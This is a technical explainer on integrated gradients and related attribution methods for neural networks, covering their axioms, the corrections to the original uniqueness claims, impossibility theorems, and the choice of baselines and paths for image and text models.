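Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by the axioms it satisfies. They found no experiment that could separate an attribution method's faults from those of the model or of the altered images used in the test. So they chose axioms, which are properties they thought every attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them all.

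### What each axiom requires

Completeness, which the previous section proved for IG, is one of these axioms. The others are:

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, so x can't get zero. |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. | For F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁, x₂ gets zero. |
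| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. | A feature that gets 1 for f and 4 for g gets 2 + 12 = 14 for 2f + 3g. |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions. | x + x and 2x have the same attributions. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | For x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both features get 1. |

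Implementation invariance matters because many networks have more weights than they need, so different sets of weights can compute the same function. Which set training finds may depend on its random starting point, and this shouldn't affect the explanation. The plain gradient satisfies the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever intermediate steps a network uses. IG only averages gradients and multiplies them by a fixed difference, so it satisfies the axiom too.

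### A network with two inputs

An example from the appendix of the 2017 paper shows how the methods differ:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The output is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 at the input (3, 1) and ReLU(−1) = 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
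| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

IG's straight path passes through the points (3α, α), where the output is ReLU(2α − 1). The gradient is zero over the first half of the path and (1, −1) over the second half, so its average is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the distances of 3 and 1 gives 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output.

At (3, 1), guided backpropagation assigns x₂ zero, although lowering x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. The backward signal at ReLU(x₂) is −1, so the method drops it. The zero attribution violates the sensitivity axiom, because the input differs from the baseline (3, 0) only in x₂ and the outputs differ. The signal at this ReLU is never positive, so guided backpropagation and the deconvnet assign x₂ zero for every input. Their attributions sum to the output at (3, 1) only by coincidence. At (4, 1) the output is 2, but both methods still give (1, 0).

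The main text of the 2017 paper gives a different reason for this failure, which is that both methods pass signals only through ReLUs that are active at the input, so, like the gradient, they miss features whose effect has levelled off. That is true of guided backpropagation but not of the deconvnet, which ignores whether a ReLU was active. The counterexample in the appendix depends instead on the removal of negative signals, a fault the plain gradient doesn't have.

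The appendix also rewrites f as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which has the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues used the two networks to argue against DeepLIFT and LRP. DeepLIFT replaces each ReLU's slope with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input between the baseline and the actual input. In the original network, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2, so the attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In the rewritten network, the outer ratio is 1 and the ratio at ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 2/3, so the attributions are (2, −1). Both pairs of attributions sum to 1.

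The objection to LRP depends on the version. The version that is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks is implementation-invariant for them.

### Rewriting a network to change its guided backpropagation map

Guided backpropagation gives the same result for both networks in that pair, but another pair shows that it isn't implementation-invariant either. Any number x₂ equals ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), so these two networks compute the same function:

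F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
G = ReLU(x₁ − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂))

At (3, 1) both outputs are 2. In F, the only ReLU is active and receives a positive signal, so guided backpropagation gives (1, −1). In G, ReLU(x₂) receives a signal of −1, which the method drops, and ReLU(−x₂) receives a signal of 1 but is inactive, so guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). The gradient is (1, −1) for both networks, and IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (3, −1) for both. A programmer could rewrite connections in a trained network this way and change its guided backpropagation maps without changing its predictions.

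Guided backpropagation also breaks the remaining axioms, as three small networks show:

- ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂) doesn't depend on x₂. At (1, 1), guided backpropagation keeps the positive signal and drops the negative one, so x₂ gets 1. This breaks the dummy axiom.
- For positive x, guided backpropagation gives 1 for ReLU(x) but 0 for −ReLU(x), where linearity requires −1.
- ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂) equals ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which treats the two features alike. Guided backpropagation gives (1, 2) at (1, 1), which breaks symmetry preservation.

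The deconvnet gives the same results for all three. The third also shows that the deconvnet isn't implementation-invariant, since it would give (1, 1) for the simpler form.

| Axiom | Gradient | Gradient times input | Deconvnet and guided backpropagation | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | no | no | no | yes |
| Completeness | no | no | no | yes |
| Dummy | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | no | yes |
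| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetry preservation | yes | yes | no | yes |

The plain gradient fails only the two axioms that compare the output at the input with the output at a baseline. Ancona and colleagues call it a local method because it describes only tiny changes around the input and uses no baseline, so these two axioms test something it isn't meant to measure. The same reason can't excuse all six of guided backpropagation's failures, because four of those axioms don't depend on that comparison.

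### Path methods

IG is one of a family of path methods, which move from the baseline to the input along some route and add up the effect of each feature's movement. If γ(α) is the point on the route at position α, the attribution of feature i is

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i · γ_i′(α) dα

where γ_i′(α) is the rate at which feature i is changing. On a straight line this rate is always x_i − x′_i, and the formula becomes the one for IG.

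The path from the baseline to the input can change the attributions completely. Suppose F = x₁ · x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the attribution of x₁ is the integral of x₂ with respect to x₁ along the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is the area under the path when x₁ is on the horizontal axis and x₂ is on the vertical axis. The attribution of x₂ is the area above the path.

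| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Move x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Move x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If x₁ moves first, the output stays at zero because x₂ is still zero. The output rises only when x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit. The attributions in each row add up to 1, the full rise in the output. All path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, so those axioms don't determine which path to use.

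The idea comes from economics, where F is the cost of meeting several participants' demands and each attribution is one participant's share of that cost. The straight-line path corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method, named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, who published *Values of Non-Atomic Games* in 1974. Eric Friedman extended the theory to other paths in *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing* (2004). As Lundstrom and colleagues state his theorem, the cost-sharing methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no feature ever reverses direction along the path.

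### Shapley values

The best-known average of path methods is the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature switches from baseline to input, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. This method satisfies every axiom in the table above but can disagree with IG. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG gives (1, 0). For the Shapley value, whichever feature switches second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each feature is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

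IG's result reflects that x₁ is the bottleneck, while the Shapley value reflects that neither feature alone can raise the output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. The methods also disagree on x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, where the Shapley value again gives each feature half of the total and IG gives x₁ 100/101 of it. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider the equal split naive because x₁ enters the product a hundred times.

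The minimum function also shows a weakness of IG, which is that its attributions can change sharply between similar inputs. IG gives (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) but (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99), so a tiny change in the second feature moves all the credit from the first feature to the second. The Shapley value gives each feature about half the credit at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLUs or max-pooling, the change in IG relative to the change in input may have no fixed limit. None of the axioms requires similar inputs to have similar attributions.

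For images, IG takes less computing time than the Shapley value. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and going through them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 forward passes, whereas IG takes 20 to 300 gradients. The Shapley value also requires the network's output for patchworks of image and baseline, which may look very different from the data the network was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort the attributions.

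### The uniqueness claims and their correction

The 2017 paper used Friedman's theorem to claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It also claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Researchers later found counterexamples to both claims.

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demands rise and that nobody's share is negative. A brighter pixel can lower a network's score, so attributions for networks have to allow negative values. Allowing them admits methods that the theorem rules out, including those whose paths double back.

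For example, a path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 0) can go through (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that x₂ rises to 1, x₁ rises to 1, and then x₂ falls back to 0. For F = x₁ + x₁ · x₂, this path gives attributions of 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. F never decreases when either feature increases between 0 and 1, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths could give a negative attribution here. Yet a path method that uses this route satisfies all four axioms. The claim is therefore false if "path methods" means averages of monotone ones, as Lundstrom and colleagues interpret it. It is an open question whether the claim would hold for averages that include other paths.

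The same route shows that completeness doesn't always imply the sensitivity axiom, although the 2017 paper stated that it does. For F = x₁ · (1 − x₂), only x₁ differs between baseline and input, and the output rises from 0 to 1. But the route changes x₁ while x₂ is 1, when x₁ has no effect on the output, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 1. Completeness does imply sensitivity for monotone paths, including the one IG uses.

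Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom singles out the averages of monotone path methods. Their proof adds a steep linear function to the network so that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the added function. They first proved this for smooth functions and then extended it to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along kinks.

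Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the other claim. Symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. The path has to keep such features equal all the way, but it can bend in every other case. In a counterexample from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, each feature follows

γ_i(t) = x′_i + d_i · t^(d_i²), where d_i = x_i − x′_i

If two features have the same baseline and input values, they move together along the path, which preserves symmetry. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0.5), the path is curved. For F = x₁ · x₂, this curved path gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas IG gives 0.25 each.

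Lerma and Lucas called their counterexample artificial and thought straight lines should not be abandoned without justification. But other researchers have since designed curved paths for practical use and proved that they preserve symmetry too. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which is unrelated to guided backpropagation, shows that symmetric features start at the same value and change at the same rate, so they remain equal along the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) cites the 2017 theorem but adds that, for a particular function, other paths may also preserve symmetry. Both methods generally violate linearity because they choose the path based on the network, and the path for a sum of two networks can differ from the path for either one.

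Symmetry preservation also has little direct effect on image classifiers. It applies to two pixels only if swapping them leaves the score unchanged for every possible image, which is hardly ever true of a convolutional network. The argument for a straight path therefore needs other axioms.

### The four characterisations of 2023

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four results that single out IG with different sets of axioms:

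| IG is the only one of these methods | that satisfies these axioms |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| Methods that use a baseline | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Methods that use a baseline | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Methods that use a baseline, for smooth (analytic) functions only | a rule for dividing credit in products of powers, continuity |

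Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the attributions. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units can make every baseline value 0 and every input value 1. All features then have equal values, so symmetry preservation requires a straight path, and changing the units back keeps it straight.

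Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64. IG gives the features 16 and 48, which matches their 1:3 ratio, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45, which doesn't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems more sensible for dividing costs among investors than for explaining a model.

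Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model's output rises with feature j at least as steeply as another model's does with feature i, everywhere between baseline and input, then j's attribution per unit of change is at least as large as i's. The result covers ReLU networks only with the added axiom of non-decreasing positivity or with a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't rely on derivatives.

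The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents, as IG does for x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂. Continuity then extends the rule to functions that sums of such products can approximate. ReLU networks aren't smooth enough for this result, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that replacing the ReLUs with smooth curves that approach them gives attributions that approach those for the original network. Like their other results on ReLU networks, this one assumes that the path doesn't run along a kink.

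These proofs make the case for IG's uniqueness stronger than it was in 2017, but each needs at least one axiom that is easier to dispute than linearity or dummy. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method and note that no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property. They recommend using the less common axioms to decide where IG is suitable. For example, proportionality would be a reason to use IG when the features are interchangeable amounts of the same thing.

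### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, no method that satisfies the completeness and linearity axioms can guarantee better answers than random guessing about the effect of changing one feature slightly. Such questions include whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. The result covers both IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

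To see why, consider models with one feature, x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Each model outputs 0 at the baseline. Its output changes linearly from x = 0 to x = 0.9, and then linearly with a different slope.

| Model | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Slope from 0.9 onwards | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

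Completeness forces the attribution to equal the total rise of 0.5 in every case. But a slight increase in x raises the output of A, lowers that of B and leaves that of C unchanged. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell which model it came from, although the plain gradient distinguishes all three. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features. The theorem needs only a weak form of linearity, which applies when the output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature.

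In the general theorem, a user has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Let p be the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and q the same for the second. A coin flip achieves p = q = 0.5, and other ways of guessing without looking at the model also give p + q = 1. For any complete and linear method and any way of interpreting its attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

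p + q ≤ 1

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. This may exclude a nearly black pixel with a black baseline. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods identify them correctly.

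So a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that changing it would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to researchers studying clinical trials who interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

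Although the plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Complete and linear methods can't guarantee this. Guided backpropagation is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it can't guarantee this either. In the two-input example, it gave x₂ zero although a small increase in x₂ lowers the output.

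### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, but a user rarely has to consider every function that a network could represent, and training might favour functions for which attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. They considered simple models of the form *a*·*x*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

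They then trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples, they changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and recorded how the output responded. They used the attributions to predict two things: whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether changing it had an unusually large effect. Predictions from IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tables, but all the methods were close to random guessing on the images.

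The image results are limited evidence about saliency maps because each test concerned a single pixel, while people usually look for bright regions. Bilodeau and colleagues also computed IG with only 20 steps, which is often too few for accurate attributions. Setting every feature in the baseline to its minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, but results with both baselines were often close to random guessing.

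A defender of IG can also reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. In the one-feature example, 0.5 correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the input. The theorem shows only that this number isn't an answer to the user's question, not that it is wrong. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it limits what users can conclude from an IG map. A bright patch on a watermark shows that the network's score changed along the path from the baseline partly because of those pixels, but not that slightly altering the watermark would change the diagnosis.

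To answer such questions directly, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. They proved that n random trials can detect it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

without ever reporting an effect for a feature that has none. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 trials are enough for a probability of 90 per cent. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 per cent change in the output with over 90 per cent probability.

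## Choosing the baseline and the path

IG satisfies completeness for any baseline, so the axioms don't determine which one to use. Depending on the baseline, an object in a photograph can receive all of the attribution or none. Researchers have proposed other baselines, averages over many baselines, and paths that aren't straight.

### Why a black baseline can't credit black pixels

A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the network relied on it, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a killer whale classified by Inception-v4, where IG with a black baseline left the black parts of the whale dark in the attribution map. With a black baseline, nearly black pixels are affected too, because a pixel of value 0.05 needs an average slope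 20 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same attribution.

Suppose a network detects a dark object on a light background with the score S = b − o, where b is the brightness of a background pixel and o is the brightness of an object pixel. In a photograph with b = 1 and o = 0, the score is 1.

| Baseline | Baseline values (b, o) | Baseline score | Attribution of b | Attribution of o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
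| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Farthest possible values | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With the same network and photograph, integrated gradients assigns all the attribution to the background when the baseline is black and all of it to the object when the baseline is white. The attributions in every row satisfy completeness.

IG gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline colour. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that this is part of what a baseline means. If black stands for "nothing here", a black pixel has nothing to contribute. But black can also be the colour of the object. The same problem occurs outside images. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of all zeros, IG would give that reading no credit for a medical model's prediction of high risk.

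### What the 2017 paper asks of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues give two criteria for the baseline. First, the network's score for it should be close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the score of the input itself. Second, the baseline should contain no signal at all, which a score of zero doesn't guarantee. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but using that image as the baseline for explaining "elephant" would put traces of the microscope and of the alteration into the map.

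Several images can meet both criteria. Sundararajan and colleagues mention that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but they preferred black because it may show edges more cleanly, which is a reason based on how the maps look. In the example above, the black, white and grey baselines all score zero and contain no object, yet they produce three different attributions.

### Blurred, random and distant baselines

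Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to a single colour:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the permitted value farthest from its value in the photograph. No pixel can match it, but it is close to a negative of the photograph, so it is full of signal.
- The blurred baseline is a smoothed copy of the photograph. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under blurring, so the map favours edges and fine texture over large even areas.
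- The uniform baseline draws every pixel at random from the permitted range. Some pixels match the photograph by chance and get almost no credit, which leaves speckles in the map.
- The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph. It has the same problem with chance matches.

To compare the baselines, they ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked pixels, and measured how far the logit fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training photographs did better than most. The blurred baseline did about as well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a baseline has an advantage when the test removes pixels in the same way. In another test, they covered a box around the centre of each map's bright area. All the baselines then did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps,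 perhaps because objects are usually near the middle of a photograph. They did not conclude which baseline is best.

Users also can't settle the question by choosing the map that looks most sensible. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which they had set the top left corner to a shade that encoded the digit. An edge detector outlined the digit neatly, but removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

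### Expected gradients

A natural remedy for chance matches is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, does this with photographs from the training data:

EG_i(x) = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Each sample uses one random training photograph as x′ and one random position α between 0 and 1, so the software doesn't have to compute a full path for every baseline. However, it needs more samples than IG before the attributions sum to the correct total, which is F(x) minus the average score of the baselines. A black pixel now gets credit because most training photographs aren't black at that position.

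Averaging also means that the attributions explain the difference between the image's score and the score for a typical photograph, rather than a black image. A typical photograph contains objects and scenery, so it doesn't meet the requirement that a baseline have no signal. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that the expected gradients method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

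The choice of baseline distribution matters as much as the choice of a single baseline. If each baseline is the photograph plus Gaussian noise, the noise raises each pixel as often as it lowers it, so in a linear model every attribution averages to zero, even for pixels with large weights. With this distribution, expected gradients resembles SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, with two differences. It multiplies the gradients by the noise instead of the input, and it computes them at random points on the path, while SmoothGrad always computes them at the noisy image.

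### Paths through blurred images

Blur IG, which Shawn Xu and colleagues published in 2020, changes the path as well as the baseline. It starts from a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens it. If L(x, t) is the photograph at blur level t, the attribution of pixel i is

BlurIG_i(x) = ∫ ∂F(L(x, t))/∂L_i · ∂L_i(x, t)/∂t dt

with t going from infinity down to 0. Complete blurring leaves an even colour, the photograph's average, so black pixels usually differ from the starting image. Even a pixel of exactly the average colour can get credit. If it lies next to a bright patch, it first brightens as the patch takes shape and then darkens again, and the score may change along the way.

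The path depends on the photograph but not on the network, so Blur IG keeps linearity and the dummy axiom. Its attributions still sum to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the blurred image, which is the baseline. It generally gives up symmetry preservation, because two pixels of the same colour can have different neighbours and so change differently along the path. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues also criticise it for losing fine detail.

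### Guided IG

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) aims to reduce noise in the attributions. On a straight path, all pixels move towards their final values together, and irrelevant pixels can receive large attributions where the network's gradient is steep. Guided IG instead moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Its attributions follow the general formula for path methods, with a path γ that depends on the network F.

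For example, F = x₁ + 3x₁x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 4 at the input (1, 1). At the baseline, the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so an idealised version of Guided IG moves x₂ first. The slope for x₂ stays at zero during this step because x₁ is still zero. Then x₁ moves with a slope of 4. The attributions are therefore 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, whereas IG gives 2.5 and 1.5.

The rule removes credit that a feature gets from steep gradients, but here it also removes credit that x₂ should get, since the output would be only 1 without x₂. Zaher and colleagues also warn that a path far from the straight line may pass through images resembling adversarial examples. Guided IG does not satisfy linearity, because its path depends on the network.

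### Paths through realistic images

A half-bright photograph is unlike most of the images that a classifier saw in training, so its gradients there may be unreliable. Manifold IG, the method that Zaher and colleagues propose, tries to use only realistic images. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it from the code. A path z(t) through the codes gives a series of images g(z(t)), where g is the reconstructing network. Manifold IG looks for the path with the shortest length

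∫₀¹ ‖d g(z(t))/dt‖ dt

and adds up the classifier's gradients along the resulting images. A shortest path on a curved surface is called a geodesic.

Zaher and colleagues report clearer maps and much greater resistance to attacks that alter an image so that its map changes but its prediction doesn't. But the map now depends on a second network. They also trained their classifiers on reconstructed images, so applying the same procedure to an existing classifier would mean retraining it and explaining the retrained version. The method generally doesn't preserve symmetry, for the same reason that Blur IG doesn't.

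*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related method that keeps the straight path but chooses the baseline so that the saliency map lines up with the directions in which realistic images vary.

### Geodesics based on the classifier

Geodesic IG, which Salek and Enguehard propose in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, needs no second network. It measures length by how much the classifier's own output changes:

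length = ∫₀¹ |Σ_i ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i · γ_i′(t)| dt

This is the total of all the rises and falls in the output along the path. The shortest possible length is the difference between the two end scores, and any path on which the output never reverses direction has this length. If the output only rises along the straight line, that line is a geodesic, so the definition gives no reason to choose another path. In practice, the version for images instead searches for a path that stays near the straight line while avoiding steep gradients.

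Salek and Enguehard support the method with a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness:

Σ_i |A_i| = |F(x) − F(x′)|

One proposed axiom requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in the output, which rules out large positive and negative attributions that cancel. The accompanying theorem is that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a geodesic, but a linear model contradicts this. For F = x₁ − x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0.5), every path gives attributions of 1 and −0.5. Their absolute values add up to 1.5, while the output rises by only 0.5, so the straight line breaks the axiom even though it is a geodesic here. The axiom is also a doubtful goal, because it doesn't allow a map to show evidence both for and against a class.

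The experimental results are better support for the method. On 100 photographs classified by a ConvNeXt, Salek and Enguehard covered the highest-ranked pixels and measured the fall in the predicted probability. The summary score was 0.27 for geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.20 for Guided IG. They report no confidence intervals. In a photograph of black jets, geodesic IG highlighted the jets, while IG with a black baseline missed them. A curved path makes this possible because a black pixel can brighten along the way and then return to black. But geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per photograph, compared with about a second for IG. Like Guided IG, it does not satisfy linearity.

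### Starting from an undecided prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, do without a fixed baseline image. They define "no information" by the network's output, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Let p be the network's probabilities for the photograph and q the uniform ones. FRInGe plans a path between the two predictions:

s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) · √p + sin(αθ) · √q] / sin θ

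where θ is the angle between the vectors √p and √q. Squaring the entries of s(α) gives the target probabilities. With two classes at 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the halfway target is 0.72 and 0.28. The method then changes the photograph in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow these targets, and adds up the gradients of the logit along the way.

The final image has a neutral prediction, but it is an altered version of the photograph and could still contain a lot of signal, like the microscope in the 2017 paper's warning. Martino and Tschiatschek address this by forcing the changes to be spatially smooth. Their results suggest that the smoothing matters more than the geometry. In tests on Inception-v3, described below, the version without smoothing had an insertion score of 0.557 and a deletion score of 0.315, both worse than ordinary IG. FRInGe does not satisfy linearity,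 and it generally does not preserve symmetry either, because smoothing treats a pixel according to its neighbours. It satisfies completeness relative to the image where the path ends.

A simpler change is to keep the straight path and give parts of it more weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* gives the general formula, with a weight g(α) at each position:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g(α) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

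Such weights generally break completeness, even if they average 1. For example, with g(α) = 2(1 − α), the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives x an attribution of 1.5 at x = 2 instead of 1.

### The variants compared

Martino and Tschiatschek tested most of these methods on the same ImageNet classifiers. The insertion test starts from a blurred photograph and restores its pixels in order of attribution, measuring how quickly the network's confidence returns. The deletion test blurs pixels of the original in the same order. A third score, magnitude-aligned insertion, also penalises a method if the share of attribution restored differs from the share of confidence regained. These are the results for Inception-v3:

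| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.647 | 0.271 | 0.673 |
| Expected gradients | 0.634 | 0.267 | 0.648 |
| Manifold IG | 0.644 | 0.281 | 0.671 |
| Guided IG | 0.675 | 0.242 | 0.701 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.668 | 0.216 | 0.647 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.690 | 0.206 | 0.660 |
| FRInGe | 0.709 | 0.240 | 0.761 |
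| Blur IG | 0.758 | 0.174 | 0.735 |

Each number is uncertain by about 0.01 to 0.02, so expected gradients and manifold IG can't be distinguished from IG on insertion and deletion. Guided IG did slightly better than IG here but slightly worse in the ConvNeXt test. Geodesic IG ordered pixels better than IG but did worse when magnitudes counted. Its attributions were also much worse at predicting the effect of small random changes, with an error of 4,760 compared with 0.032 for IG.

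Blur IG has the best insertion and deletion scores. Both tests replace pixels with blurred ones, and Martino and Tschiatschek warn that this may favour a method whose path consists of blurred images. FRInGe also has some advantage in the comparison, because they tuned its settings on some of the same photographs, using insertion and deletion among the criteria. SmoothGrad uses neither a baseline nor a path, but it scored better than IG, expected gradients, manifold IG, Guided IG and geodesic IG on both insertion and deletion.

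### Words as inputs

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. IG computes an attribution for each number and usually adds these attributions up to give one per word. A baseline therefore has to be a set of embeddings, and there is no obvious equivalent of a black image.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings of all zeros as the baseline. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of zero. For their translation network, they set every embedding to zero except those that mark the start and end of the sentence. They acknowledged that, unlike a black image, a zero embedding isn't a valid input.

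A second option is the padding token, which programmers add to short texts to bring them up to a common length. It is a valid token, but models normally ignore padding, so they may never have learned to treat its embedding as a neutral word. Some software fixes this embedding at zero, which makes this baseline identical to the all-zero embedding.

The third option is the mask token of models such as BERT, which are trained to predict hidden words. A mask stands for an unknown word, so it comes close to representing missing information. But BERT's training hides only about 15 per cent of the words in a text, so a sentence made entirely of masks is still unlike the text it was trained on. Models that only predict the next word usually have no mask token.

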